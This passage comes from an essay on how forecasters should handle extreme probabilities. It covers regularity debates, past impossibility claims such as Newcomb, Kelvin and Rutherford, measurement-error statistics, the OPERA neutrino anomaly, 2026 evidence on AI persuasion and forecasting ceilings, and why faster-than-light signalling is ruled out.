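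The best-known objection involves a dart thrown at random at the line between 0 and 1. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek argues that the dart could land on any point, yet each exact point has probability zero, because there are too many points for each to have an ordinary positive probability if the total is to be 1. Defenders of regularity answer that each point could have an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2013), Alexander Pruss proves that even this fails if the set of possibilities is large enough. Hofweber rejects arguments of this type in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* (2014) and says that suitable infinitesimals exist for a set of any size. The dispute continues. In *Not staying regular?* (2025), Thong showed that four claims about rational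 belief cannot all be true, although he considers each at least plausible or others have defended it.

Forecasters don't need to settle this argument. Hájek gets probabilities of zero by dividing probability among infinitely many points, such as the points a dart could hit. The question of whether any agent can signal faster than light has only two answers, and the dart example gives no reason to assign either of them a probability of zero.

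### Why a fixed floor does not work

Never assigning a probability below 1% or above 99%, as some people do to avoid overconfidence, quickly leads to incoherence. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, giving each ticket 1% makes the total 1,000%. Likewise, if someone lists 300 methods for sending a signal faster than light and gives each a 1% chance of being the first to succeed, the total is 300%, although at most one can be first. A floor of one in a million fails in the same way for a lottery with a billion tickets.

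A probability floor also makes the answer depend on the wording of the question. A forecaster who gives the minimum of 1% to "some machine can create energy from nothing" could split the claim into ten mutually exclusive designs, give each one 1%, and end up with 10% without any new evidence.

Election forecasts can be overconfident or too cautious. Just before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's model gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. A more conservative assumption would have lowered this to about 95%, according to the consortium's post *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, which also warned that probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave her a 60–70% chance, and she lost. The logarithmic score penalizes a 99% forecast for Clinton by about 4.6 points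 and a 65% forecast by about 1.05. In 2020, however, FiveThirtyEight was too cautious when it gave Joe Biden a 6% chance of winning South Dakota, a safely Republican state where about 1% would have been more sensible.

The most extreme mistakes come from treating the probability an argument gives for its conclusion as the probability that the conclusion is true. One creationist calculation put the odds that God created the first living cell at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to 1. The arithmetic may well be right for 60,000 proteins coming together by pure chance, but biologists do not think cells arose that way, so the calculation is almost no evidence about whether God created them. Its author should have included the chance that the model was wrong, which would have outweighed everything else in the calculation.

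Warnings like this can be taken too far, as people who defend confident forecasts point out. A general worry about human error is a poor reason to change a particular probability, especially if the change gives a far-fetched idea more attention than its evidence deserves. Strong evidence can also build up quickly. Thirty independent observations that each double the odds take a claim from even odds to more than a billion to one.

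They also object to the common test of asking whether someone could make 1,000 similar judgements and be wrong only once. Few people could do this for difficult criminal trials, but a careful person with a calculator could probably say which of the first 1,000 odd numbers are prime with at most one mistake. Much of the skill therefore lies in telling easy questions from hard ones. Doubters answer that this skill can fail too, and that knowing about Kelvin's mistake may not protect modern physicists, because Kelvin knew about earlier mistakes and still made his own.

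A forecaster can accept points from both sides by estimating P(not A) and P(X | not A) for each claim. The result may be 5% for one claim and one in ten million for another.

### What a track record can certify

A forecaster might cite a record of being right to justify extreme confidence. Suppose they have made *n* independent claims at the same level of confidence and none has failed. If their true error rate were *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude an error rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. A single failure raises the number of claims needed by more than half.

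| Error rate to exclude | Claims needed with no failures | Claims needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Someone who settled one claim every working day would need about 12 years to reach 3,000 and 120 years to reach 30,000. The claims would also have to be independent and about equally hard. Correctly rejecting 3,000 designs for perpetual-motion machines, which all fail because energy is conserved, would be little evidence of a forecaster's judgement on other subjects, because it applies one law many times. The forecaster could not rely on the record of scientists in general either, because that record is not perfect. Even physicists have often understated the margins of error for constants they measured.

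A credence above about 99.9% therefore has to come from the structure of the evidence for the particular claim. Independent tests help because a fault in one instrument is unlikely to appear in another that works differently, and independent derivations help in the same way. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

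Flaws in different arguments are unrelated less often than they seem to be. As with obstacles that rest on the same assumption, if two arguments had a one in 10,000 chance of sharing a mistake, the chance that both fail would rise to about one in 10,000, and a third argument with the same weakness would barely lower it. In 2007, for example, one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because the designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had also missed. Ord and colleagues recommend having separate people repeat the calculations, looking for other theories that lead to the same answer, and setting up a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

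Everyday use also checks physical theories. Power companies measure how much fuel they burn and how much electricity they sell, and they would notice if energy regularly appeared from nowhere. Nobody designed these measurements to test physics, and the people who make them would profit from finding an exception. Such evidence can justify much more extreme odds than a personal track record could, but only within the tested regime, the range of energies, distances, sizes and conditions in which people have checked the theory. A power station's accounts provide very little evidence about what happens near a black hole.

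## How past claims of impossibility and reported violations turned out

People who distrust limits often cite eminent scientists who called something impossible shortly before someone did it, while people who trust limits can cite the centuries of failed attempts to build a perpetual motion machine. Either set of cases could serve as a reference class, meaning a group of past cases whose failure rate gives a starting probability for a new one. Before using one, a forecaster has to find out what went wrong in each case and how it was selected.

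### Limits that fell

In October 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine was probably beyond human reach. Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by eight, so he reasoned that large machines should fly worse than small ones. The Wright brothers flew that December. Newcomb's scaling rule is correct for machines of the same shape and materials flying at the same speed, but lift also rises with the square of the speed, and petrol engines had become light enough to provide the speed needed. The flight contradicted no law of physics, only an engineering judgement that Newcomb had presented as something close to a proof.

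Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, by contrast, was a real calculation. He treated the Earth as a solid ball that began at one temperature and lost heat only by conduction. As such a ball cools, the temperature rises less steeply with depth near its surface, so the steepness gives the age:

t = T² / (π κ G²)

Here T is the starting temperature, κ describes how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. In the 1860s, Kelvin used a T of about 3,900 °C and a G of about 1 °C per 27 metres to calculate an age of 98 million years, and allowed a range of 20 to 400 million. He later narrowed this to 20 to 40 million. The Earth's accepted age is about 4.5 billion years.

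The law of heat conduction was right, but Kelvin wrongly assumed that heat moves through the deep Earth only by conduction. His former assistant John Perry raised this objection with him in 1895, while Kelvin was still defending his figure. Perry argued that if the interior carried heat outwards more easily, the Earth could be billions of years old and still show the same temperatures near its surface. This mistake mattered more than the omission of radioactivity, which usually gets the blame. The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter argued in 2007 that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model would have changed his answer very little.

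Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was thinking of experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the whole process used more energy than it produced, and it still does. Rutherford knew of no reaction that could keep itself going. Chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons at the end of 1938, and physicists soon realised that each split releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. A team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction in December 1942. The chain reaction was a substitute route, in the sense used for Abbe's limit on microscopes.

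The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a "failure of nerve", the critic has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke gave Newcomb as an example. In a "failure of imagination", the critic fails to allow for a decisive fact that has not yet been discovered, as Rutherford did.

Clarke's most useful example for a forecaster is the chemist A. W. Bickerton's 1926 argument that a flight to the Moon was impossible. Lifting one gram out of the Earth's gravity takes about 15,000 calories, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, so Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself. Both figures are roughly right, yet a Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the Earth and leaves the exhaust behind, so most of the fuel never has to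 make the journey. Bickerton's limit applies only to a machine that has to lift all its fuel out of the Earth's gravity.

None of these people was wrong because a law of physics failed, but laws do sometimes fail. Until 1956 physicists believed that the laws of nature were the same for any process and its mirror image, a principle called parity conservation. That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang checked the existing experiments and found that none had tested this for the weak nuclear force, which causes some radioactive decays. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then lined up the spins of cobalt nuclei in a magnetic field and found that more electrons came out in one direction than the other. Other physicists confirmed the effect almost at once. The law had failed outside the range where physicists had tested it. As far as anyone has found, it still holds for electromagnetism, which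 was within that range.

### Limits that have stood

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three geometrical problems: doubling the cube, trisecting the angle and squaring the circle. At the time nobody could prove that perpetual motion or any of the three constructions was impossible. Mathematicians proved in 1837 and 1882 that the constructions are impossible with a ruler and compass, and physicists worked out the conservation of energy in the 1840s. In 250 years the Academy has not had to reverse any of the four decisions.

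Whether a claim of impossibility holds up can also depend on its wording. Alchemists failed to make gold from other metals, and chemistry still offers no way to do it, but physicists have done it with particle accelerators, in amounts far too small to sell. The claim that nobody can make gold has therefore proved false, though it still holds if limited to chemical means.

Clarke concluded that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His examples cannot show how often such scientists are wrong, because he was looking for mistakes. People don't tell stories about a scientist who correctly dismisses a perpetual-motion machine. Suppose experts made 1,000 claims of impossibility and 50 were wrong. If a writer describes 19 of the wrong claims and one of the correct ones, the reader sees a failure rate of 95% instead of 5%.

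The timing of the claims adds to this, because people seldom argue that something is impossible until others are seriously trying to do it. The quotable claims therefore cluster in the years just before a breakthrough. Newcomb, for example, wrote while Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was testing a piloted aircraft on the Potomac.

A list of surviving limits has the opposite bias, since a claim can survive because nobody has refuted it yet. Newcomb's argument against heavier-than-air flight would have been on the list in November 1903, a month before the Wright brothers flew.

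Nobody has a complete register of impossibility claims, so their overall failure rate is unknown. The known cases suggest that a claim's reliability depends more on the type of support behind it than on the fame of the person making it. Newcomb and Rutherford based their claims on a survey of the methods they knew, and both were shown to be wrong within ten years. Perpetual motion would violate a law that people test constantly, and the claim that it is impossible has survived far more attempts to refute it.

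### How often measurements miss by more than they should

Published measurements make a fairer sample, because researchers can count all of them, including the unremarkable ones. A physicist normally reports a value with a standard error, which describes how far off the value is likely to be. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and the physicist has estimated their size well, the true value will lie within one standard error about 68% of the time and within two about 95%.

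In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, much more precise values. Of 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958, fewer than half came within one standard error of the value physicists later accepted. About 18 should have if the stated errors were accurate. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors for other constants too, much as people in psychology experiments are too sure of their answers to quiz questions.

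*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), a far larger study, covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and laboratory comparisons. Bailey took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by their combined standard error. The table shows how often this ratio exceeded two, five and ten.

| Type of measurement | Over 2 | Over 5 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
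| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | about 10⁻²¹% |

The figures for constants come from only seven quantities and 320 measurements, and part of the excess comes from Newton's gravitational constant, which is very hard to measure. The overall pattern does not depend on these figures. Moving from five standard errors to ten should make a disagreement about 10¹⁶ times rarer, but in practice it made disagreements only about three to seven times rarer.

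Bad luck cannot produce numbers like these, and Bailey also rules out publication bias as the main cause, since journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result at five standard errors that they published. Most large disagreements come from problems the researchers did not know about. In 1996 a German team's value for the gravitational constant was 50 standard errors from the accepted one, and tracing the error to a wrong assumption about one component took eight years. At an American laboratory, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of some water as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true figure was about 31.

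Careful measurement makes large disagreements less common but doesn't eliminate them. Bailey estimates that even the best scientists, measuring familiar things with similar methods, will differ by more than five standard errors about once in 1,000 comparisons, which is more than 1,000 times the expected rate. The real rate may be higher, because laboratories using the same method can make the same errors. Physics measurements published around the same time also agree better than those published further apart, which suggests that physicists' expectations or common methods influence the results.

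These mistakes concern the size of a quantity, so they are weak evidence that the underlying laws are wrong. A poor measurement of the speed of light, for example, does not mean that anything can travel faster than light. Such mistakes matter much more when someone reports that a law has been broken, because these reports usually rely on a measurement that differs from the law's prediction by many standard errors.

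### The neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. The physicists had timed them over the 730 kilometres from CERN to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to travel that far, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner, a speed about 0.0025% faster than light.

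The first version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) gave a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error, from sources such as clocks and cables, of 7.4 nanoseconds. The combined error is the square root of 6.9² + 7.4², or about 10.1 nanoseconds, so the neutrinos' measured early arrival was six standard errors from zero. If the errors were normally distributed and the estimates included every source of error, chance alone would produce a result that early about once in a billion experiments.

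A forecaster reading this in 2011 could have worked out a new credence from three numbers. The first two below are illustrations.

- The prior probability that neutrinos really do beat light by this much is one in a million.
- The chance that an experiment of this kind has a hidden error large enough to imitate the effect is one in 100.
- The chance of a random fluctuation that large is one in a billion.

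If the effect is real, assume that the experiment was certain to find it. Then

P(real | report) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.01 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The report should therefore make the forecaster about 100 times more willing to believe in faster-than-light neutrinos, while leaving them almost sure that something is wrong with the experiment.

As with the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, the answer depends almost entirely on the chance of a mistake. It would still be one in 10,000 if OPERA had claimed 20 standard errors instead of six, or had collected more neutrinos with the same equipment. Bailey's rate of 2.4% for particle-physics disagreements beyond five standard errors suggests that one in 100 was a reasonable guess for that chance. However, his figure covers errors in either direction, and either of the two experiments being compared could be at fault.

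Checking the equipment or running an independent experiment could change the answer. With these figures, each independent confirmation would multiply the odds by up to 100. At the full factor of 100, confirmation by a second laboratory would bring the probability to about 1%, by a third to 50% and by a fourth to 99%. The laboratories would need separate clocks, cables and distance surveys for their results to count as independent.

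The physicists found two faults in the winter of 2011–12. An optical fibre carrying the time signal was not fully plugged in, which made the neutrinos seem roughly 70 nanoseconds early. A slightly fast clock hid about 15 nanoseconds of this. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, based on 15,223 neutrino events, reports an arrival time consistent with the speed of light. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) timed a handful of neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector and also found no sign that they were early. OPERA repeated its measurement in 2012 with a beam made for the purpose, and the neutrinos no longer appeared to arrive early.

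Older evidence also supported a low prior for faster-than-light neutrinos. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth a few hours before its light, as expected, since light takes longer to get out of a collapsing star. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had far less energy than the ones from CERN, so they don't rule out the possibility that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light, but that hypothesis is more specific and so less probable.

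The same calculation would have given a different answer for parity. Lee and Yang had shown that parity conservation was untested for the weak force, so a sensible prior for a violation was perhaps one in ten or one in 100, and Wu's result would have made a violation more likely than not. A forecaster can therefore accept one reported violation more quickly than another without being inconsistent.

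### Claimed ceilings on AI

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that human limitations are rarely severe enough for AI to far outperform people, as it did in chess. They predicted that it would not do so in forecasting or persuasion.

On forecasting, their claim was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" in predicting elections and other geopolitical events. They were most confident of this where the people work as a team and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

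The claim resembles Newcomb's more than Kelvin's. It rests on a judgement about how far performance can exceed the human level, and no law or theorem supports it. It also has no deadline and does not define "meaningfully". In September 2026 both halves of the claim looked less likely to hold than they had a year earlier.

#### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points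 compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, the gap narrowed to 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited it to messages of about 50 words. Without those restrictions, the AI wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Across the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

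None of this tests the prediction, because agreeing with a policy is not acting against one's own interest. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing it. Participants who had just earned a £1 bonus talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give any part of the bonus to that charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

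These donors gave up their own money, and the AI's lead was large enough to be meaningful. But £1 is a small sacrifice for a cause many people are glad to support, and much less than a fraud victim loses. Each canvasser also worked alone. A team could share the typing, and a person with a file of prepared facts could send them much faster, which might close a gap that seems to come from speed. Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned both conditions, but nobody has tested them.

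When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters for elections but much less for a single act such as a bank transfer. Overall, the experiments are strong evidence against the claim as it applies to single trained persuaders working by text with strangers, and moderate evidence against it for acts that require a greater sacrifice.

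#### Forecasting

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Before the win, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, had described that essay's predictions on forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified".

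The Cup does not settle the forecasting half as the authors framed it. Its questions covered only about four months and included topics far from geopolitics, such as the price of oil and a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants compete as individuals and are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results", even though its author works with an AI forecasting company. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its selected Pro Forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

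A second piece of evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, people whose forecasts have been unusually accurate across many questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which doesn't show that the models outperformed them. *Not So Fast*, a response from Good Judgment, which has a stake in the question because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that AI models may be copying prediction-market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

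*The copier line* followed up this objection using 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than simply repeating the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. A market price combines the views of many traders who can use all sorts of tools, so it is a fair stand-in for the teams Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. On this evidence, their claim had not yet failed.

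Some AI developers have reported huge profits from betting against the markets, including one who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Such stories reach the newspapers for the same reason that Newcomb's essay did, while accounts that lost $35 are rarely reported.

#### The authors' reply

Before any of these 2026 results, Narayanan and Kapoor answered an objection from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He had argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to expect them to be near the best possible score. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they replied that they had meant people using polls, statistics and computers, not unaided biological ability, and that advances in AI will improve those tools as well. They believe that trained teams are already close to the "irreducible error", the part of the future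 that nobody could predict from the available data, though they accept that better data would reduce it. They also say that enormous amounts of calculation do not help in forecasting as they do in chess.

This reply makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. If the human team may use the best AI as a tool, the team can match the AI by copying its answers, and the AI could outperform the team only if the people made those answers worse. The original phrase "simple automated tools" seems to exclude using the best AI, so anyone who bets on the claim should say exactly which tools are allowed.

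The disagreement is then about how much predictable error is left. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sport and 6% for film takings. Alexander argues that these small margins don't show that forecasters had nearly reached the limit, because leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable by keeping teams evenly matched. He adds that on Metaculus questions, skilled forecasters have already removed about three times as much error as the sports results would suggest is possible. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people.

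Even so, his estimates of the remaining gain are modest. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would assign it on average. Comparisons with past advances in forecasting and with chess give 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits the method is rough, but if it is even approximately right, AI could beat every human team and the two sides could still disagree about whether a gain of four percentage points is "meaningful".

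They could avoid that argument by fixing a margin now. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters led the AI model GPT-4.5 by 0.02 on the Brier score. A usable version of the claim would be that "by the end of 2028, no AI system will beat a team of ten superforecasters by 0.02 or more on at least 200 geopolitical questions, if the team may use search engines and spreadsheets but no language models." AI systems closed most or all of a gap that size in under a year, so a credence of 90% in this version is hard to justify, but the market-price results are a good reason not to go down to 10%.

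## Physical law: no signalling faster than light

The ban on faster-than-light signalling rests on relativity, so it has much better support than any claim about how well machines could predict elections. A forecaster still has to consider that the ban could fail, either because physicists one day discard relativity, as they have discarded other successful theories, or because a superintelligence uses a law that nobody has discovered.

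A signal here means a message whose content the sender chooses. It travels faster than light if it arrives before a flash sent at the same moment through empty space would. A laser spot swept across the Moon can move faster than light, but it carries no message from one side of the Moon to the other, because all its light comes from the Earth. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so a radio beam through air overtakes it without breaking any physical law.

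### How much of everyday physics is settled

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life, namely those of the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. His argument would rule out most of the unknown particles and forces that a superintelligence might hope to use.

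An effective field theory describes what happens below a certain energy without describing what happens above it. Undiscovered heavy particles can affect such a theory, but at low energies they only shift constants that physicists have already measured, such as the charge of the electron, and add corrections that shrink as the energy falls. The theory therefore has its own range of validity, and once experiments have confirmed it within that range, a discovery at higher energies should not overturn it there.

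Experimenters have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. A chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule, and splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million. Almost everything people do with matter happens far below the tested limit.

An undiscovered particle could matter at these energies if it were light enough. But to affect atoms, it would have to interact with electrons, protons or neutrons. In quantum field theory, an interaction that lets a particle bounce off an electron also lets an electron and its antiparticle create that particle when they collide. Colliders should therefore have produced it already, unless it interacts too weakly to affect atoms noticeably. An unknown long-range force would disturb sensitive measurements of the attraction between small weights. These measurements have ruled out new forces as strong as gravity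 at distances down to less than a tenth of a millimetre.

Carroll's argument assumes that quantum mechanics holds, that influences pass from each place to its neighbours, and that gravity is weak, so it doesn't apply near a black hole. It also assumes Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. The light-speed limit follows from this principle, so using the argument to establish the limit would be circular. The argument can still show that an undiscovered particle or force at work in everyday matter is a poor candidate for breaking the limit.

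### Discarded theories

The history of science gives a reason to doubt any argument of this kind. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists theories that made successful predictions before scientists abandoned them, including one that treated heat as a fluid and another that relied on the ether, a medium that physicists believed carried light waves. Philosophers have used such cases to argue that, because many successful theories turned out to be false, scientists will probably abandon today's successful theories too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* sets it out.

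The usual reply is that new theories keep the old predictions wherever people have tested them. Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light glass reflects by imagining waves in the ether, and physicists still use his equations though they no longer believe in the ether. Einstein replaced Newton's mechanics, but the kinetic energy of an airliner flying at 250 metres per second differs by less than one part in a trillion between the two theories. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), Frank Wilczek, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, expects physicists to add to the Core Theory but keep its core. He notes that they have tested it under far more extreme conditions than chemists, biologists or engineers need.

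For a forecaster, this reply is largely convincing, because a forecast depends much more on a theory's predictions than on its account of what the world is made of. However, the reply supports a limit only under the conditions in which the theory has been tested. The claim that nobody can make gold, for example, failed only at nuclear energies, far outside the range of chemistry. A new theory can also add limits. Newton's mechanics had no top speed, and a forecaster in 1850 who worried that physicists might replace it would not have guessed that the replacement would forbid something the old theory allowed.

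### The air conditioner

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument from unknown laws with an air conditioner in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. People in an earlier century who were shown its design could study every part and still not understand why cold air came out, because they didn't know the rules for how fluids cool when they evaporate and expand. A superintelligence might likewise design something that depends on regularities nobody knows today.

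The argument is strong because it doesn't require existing knowledge to be false. People in the earlier century could have been right about everything they believed about air and still have left the air conditioner off their list of possible machines. Asking them which law it would break, or how it could work, would not have helped.

Unlike modern physicists, they had no precise theory of heat, so they had never tested one at the temperatures and pressures at which the machine works. To judge whether a similar surprise could produce a faster-than-light signal, a forecaster can ask what kinds of regularity might still be unknown and whether an agent could reach them with the energy available to it.

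- **Unknown consequences of known laws.** This is by far the largest group. Physicists in 1986 did not expect certain ceramics to conduct electricity without resistance at fairly high temperatures, although no new fundamental law was involved. The human mind, which is Yudkowsky's main concern, probably belongs here too. Surprises of this kind can be cheap to exploit, but they can't provide a faster-than-light signal. If every part of a machine obeys Lorentz invariance, so does the whole machine.
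- **Heavy particles.** An agent would need collisions above the energies physicists have tested. Most heavy particles would decay almost at once, and they would also have to break Lorentz invariance to be of any use.
- **Particles that barely interact.** Dark matter may consist of these. Sending a message with them is hard but not out of the question. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, sent the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock with a neutrino beam, at about one bit every ten seconds. The message travelled no faster than light.
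- **Strong gravity.** The energies needed are enormous, as the designs for warp drives show.
- **Failures of quantum mechanics in large, complicated systems.** These would need little energy. Experimenters have confirmed quantum behaviour in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, but nobody has tested it in a machine with millions of carefully entangled parts.

The last group should worry a forecaster most. Carroll's tested range is defined by energy, and a superintelligence could build low-energy arrangements of matter unlike anything in nature. Even so, only a very particular kind of failure of known physics there would allow a message to travel faster than light.

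The opposite position, that a superintelligence "will find a way", is also an untested extrapolation. The examples that seem to support it, such as microscopes that got round Abbe's limit, all come from problems that turned out to have a solution. Messages went from a few metres per second on horseback to the speed of light by radio by 1900, but they have become no faster since, even though the number of physicists and their computing power have grown enormously. A superintelligence would be a much bigger change than that growth, so this record is only moderate evidence about what it could do.

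### Why a faster signal could reach the past

Under special relativity, a signal sufficiently faster than light could be used to send a message to the past, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

Suppose a spaceship passes the Earth at 60% of the speed of light, and the ship's crew and a crew on Earth both set their clocks to zero as it goes by. At this speed, each crew calculates that the other's clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25. Suppose each crew also has a transmitter whose messages arrive instantly according to the sender.

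1. The Earth sends a message when its clock reads 10 years. By the Earth's reckoning, the ship's clock reads 10 / 1.25 = 8 years at that moment, so the message reaches the ship at 8 years.
2. The ship replies at once. By the ship's reckoning, the Earth's clock reads 8 / 1.25 = 6.4 years at that moment, so the reply reaches the Earth at 6.4 years.

People on Earth receive the reply 3.6 years before they send the original message. If the reply is "do not send anything" and they obey, they never send the message that the reply answers.

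The signals need not be instantaneous. If they travel at speed *u* relative to whoever sends them, and the ship moves at speed *v*, the reply arrives before the first message leaves whenever

v > 2uc² / (u² + c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. For signals at three times the speed of light, the right-hand side is 0.6*c*, so a ship going any faster than the one in the example would create a loop. For any signal speed above that of light, some ship speed below that of light is enough. If the signal is only slightly too fast, the ship has to travel at very nearly the speed of light.

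The reasoning uses two premises that someone could reject. One is that the ship's transmitter works just as well as the Earth's, which is an application of Lorentz invariance. The other is that nobody can send messages to their own past. As with the no-go theorems that Dardashti analyses, at least one of the conflicting assumptions must be dropped, and here they are faster-than-light signals, Lorentz invariance and the ban on messages to the past. A few physicists have explored dropping the ban, for example by supposing that the message always gets garbled or ignored, so that no contradiction arises. Most reject faster-than-light signals instead, because Lorentz invariance has passed every test and nobody has seen an effect come before its cause.

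### Why entangled particles carry no messages

Quantum mechanics seems to offer another route to faster-than-light signalling. Two particles are entangled if quantum mechanics can fully describe the pair but not each particle on its own. An experimenter who measures one can then predict the result of a matching measurement on the other, however far away it is. Experiments have confirmed that these correlations are too strong for each particle to have carried ordinary instructions from the start.

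Suppose Alice and Bob each take one of a pair of entangled photons, and Alice tries to send a message by choosing how to measure hers. If she tests for vertical or horizontal polarisation, Bob's photon is then vertical half the time and horizontal half the time. If she tests along the two diagonals instead, his photon is polarised along each diagonal half the time.

Bob has a filter that passes vertical light. In the first case every vertical photon gets through and every horizontal one is blocked, so half get through. In the second case each diagonal photon has a 50% chance, so again half get through. Half still get through if Bob turns the filter to an angle θ from the vertical. In the first case the chances for the two kinds of photon are then cos²θ and sin²θ, which average one half, and the chances in the second case also average one half. Bob can see the correlation only after Alice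 sends him her results, which she has to do by ordinary means.

The no-signalling theorem extends this to every entangled system and every operation Alice could perform. Let ρ be the state of the pair, and let each possible result of her operation correspond to an operator Kᵢ that acts on her particle alone. Physicists get Bob's statistics by averaging over Alice's side, an operation they write as Tr_A. The state Bob sees after she acts is

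Tr_A [ Σᵢ (Kᵢ ⊗ 1) ρ (Kᵢ† ⊗ 1) ] = Tr_A [ρ]

because Σᵢ Kᵢ†Kᵢ = 1, which expresses the fact that the probabilities of her results add up to one. The right-hand side does not contain the Kᵢ, so nothing she chooses affects what he sees.

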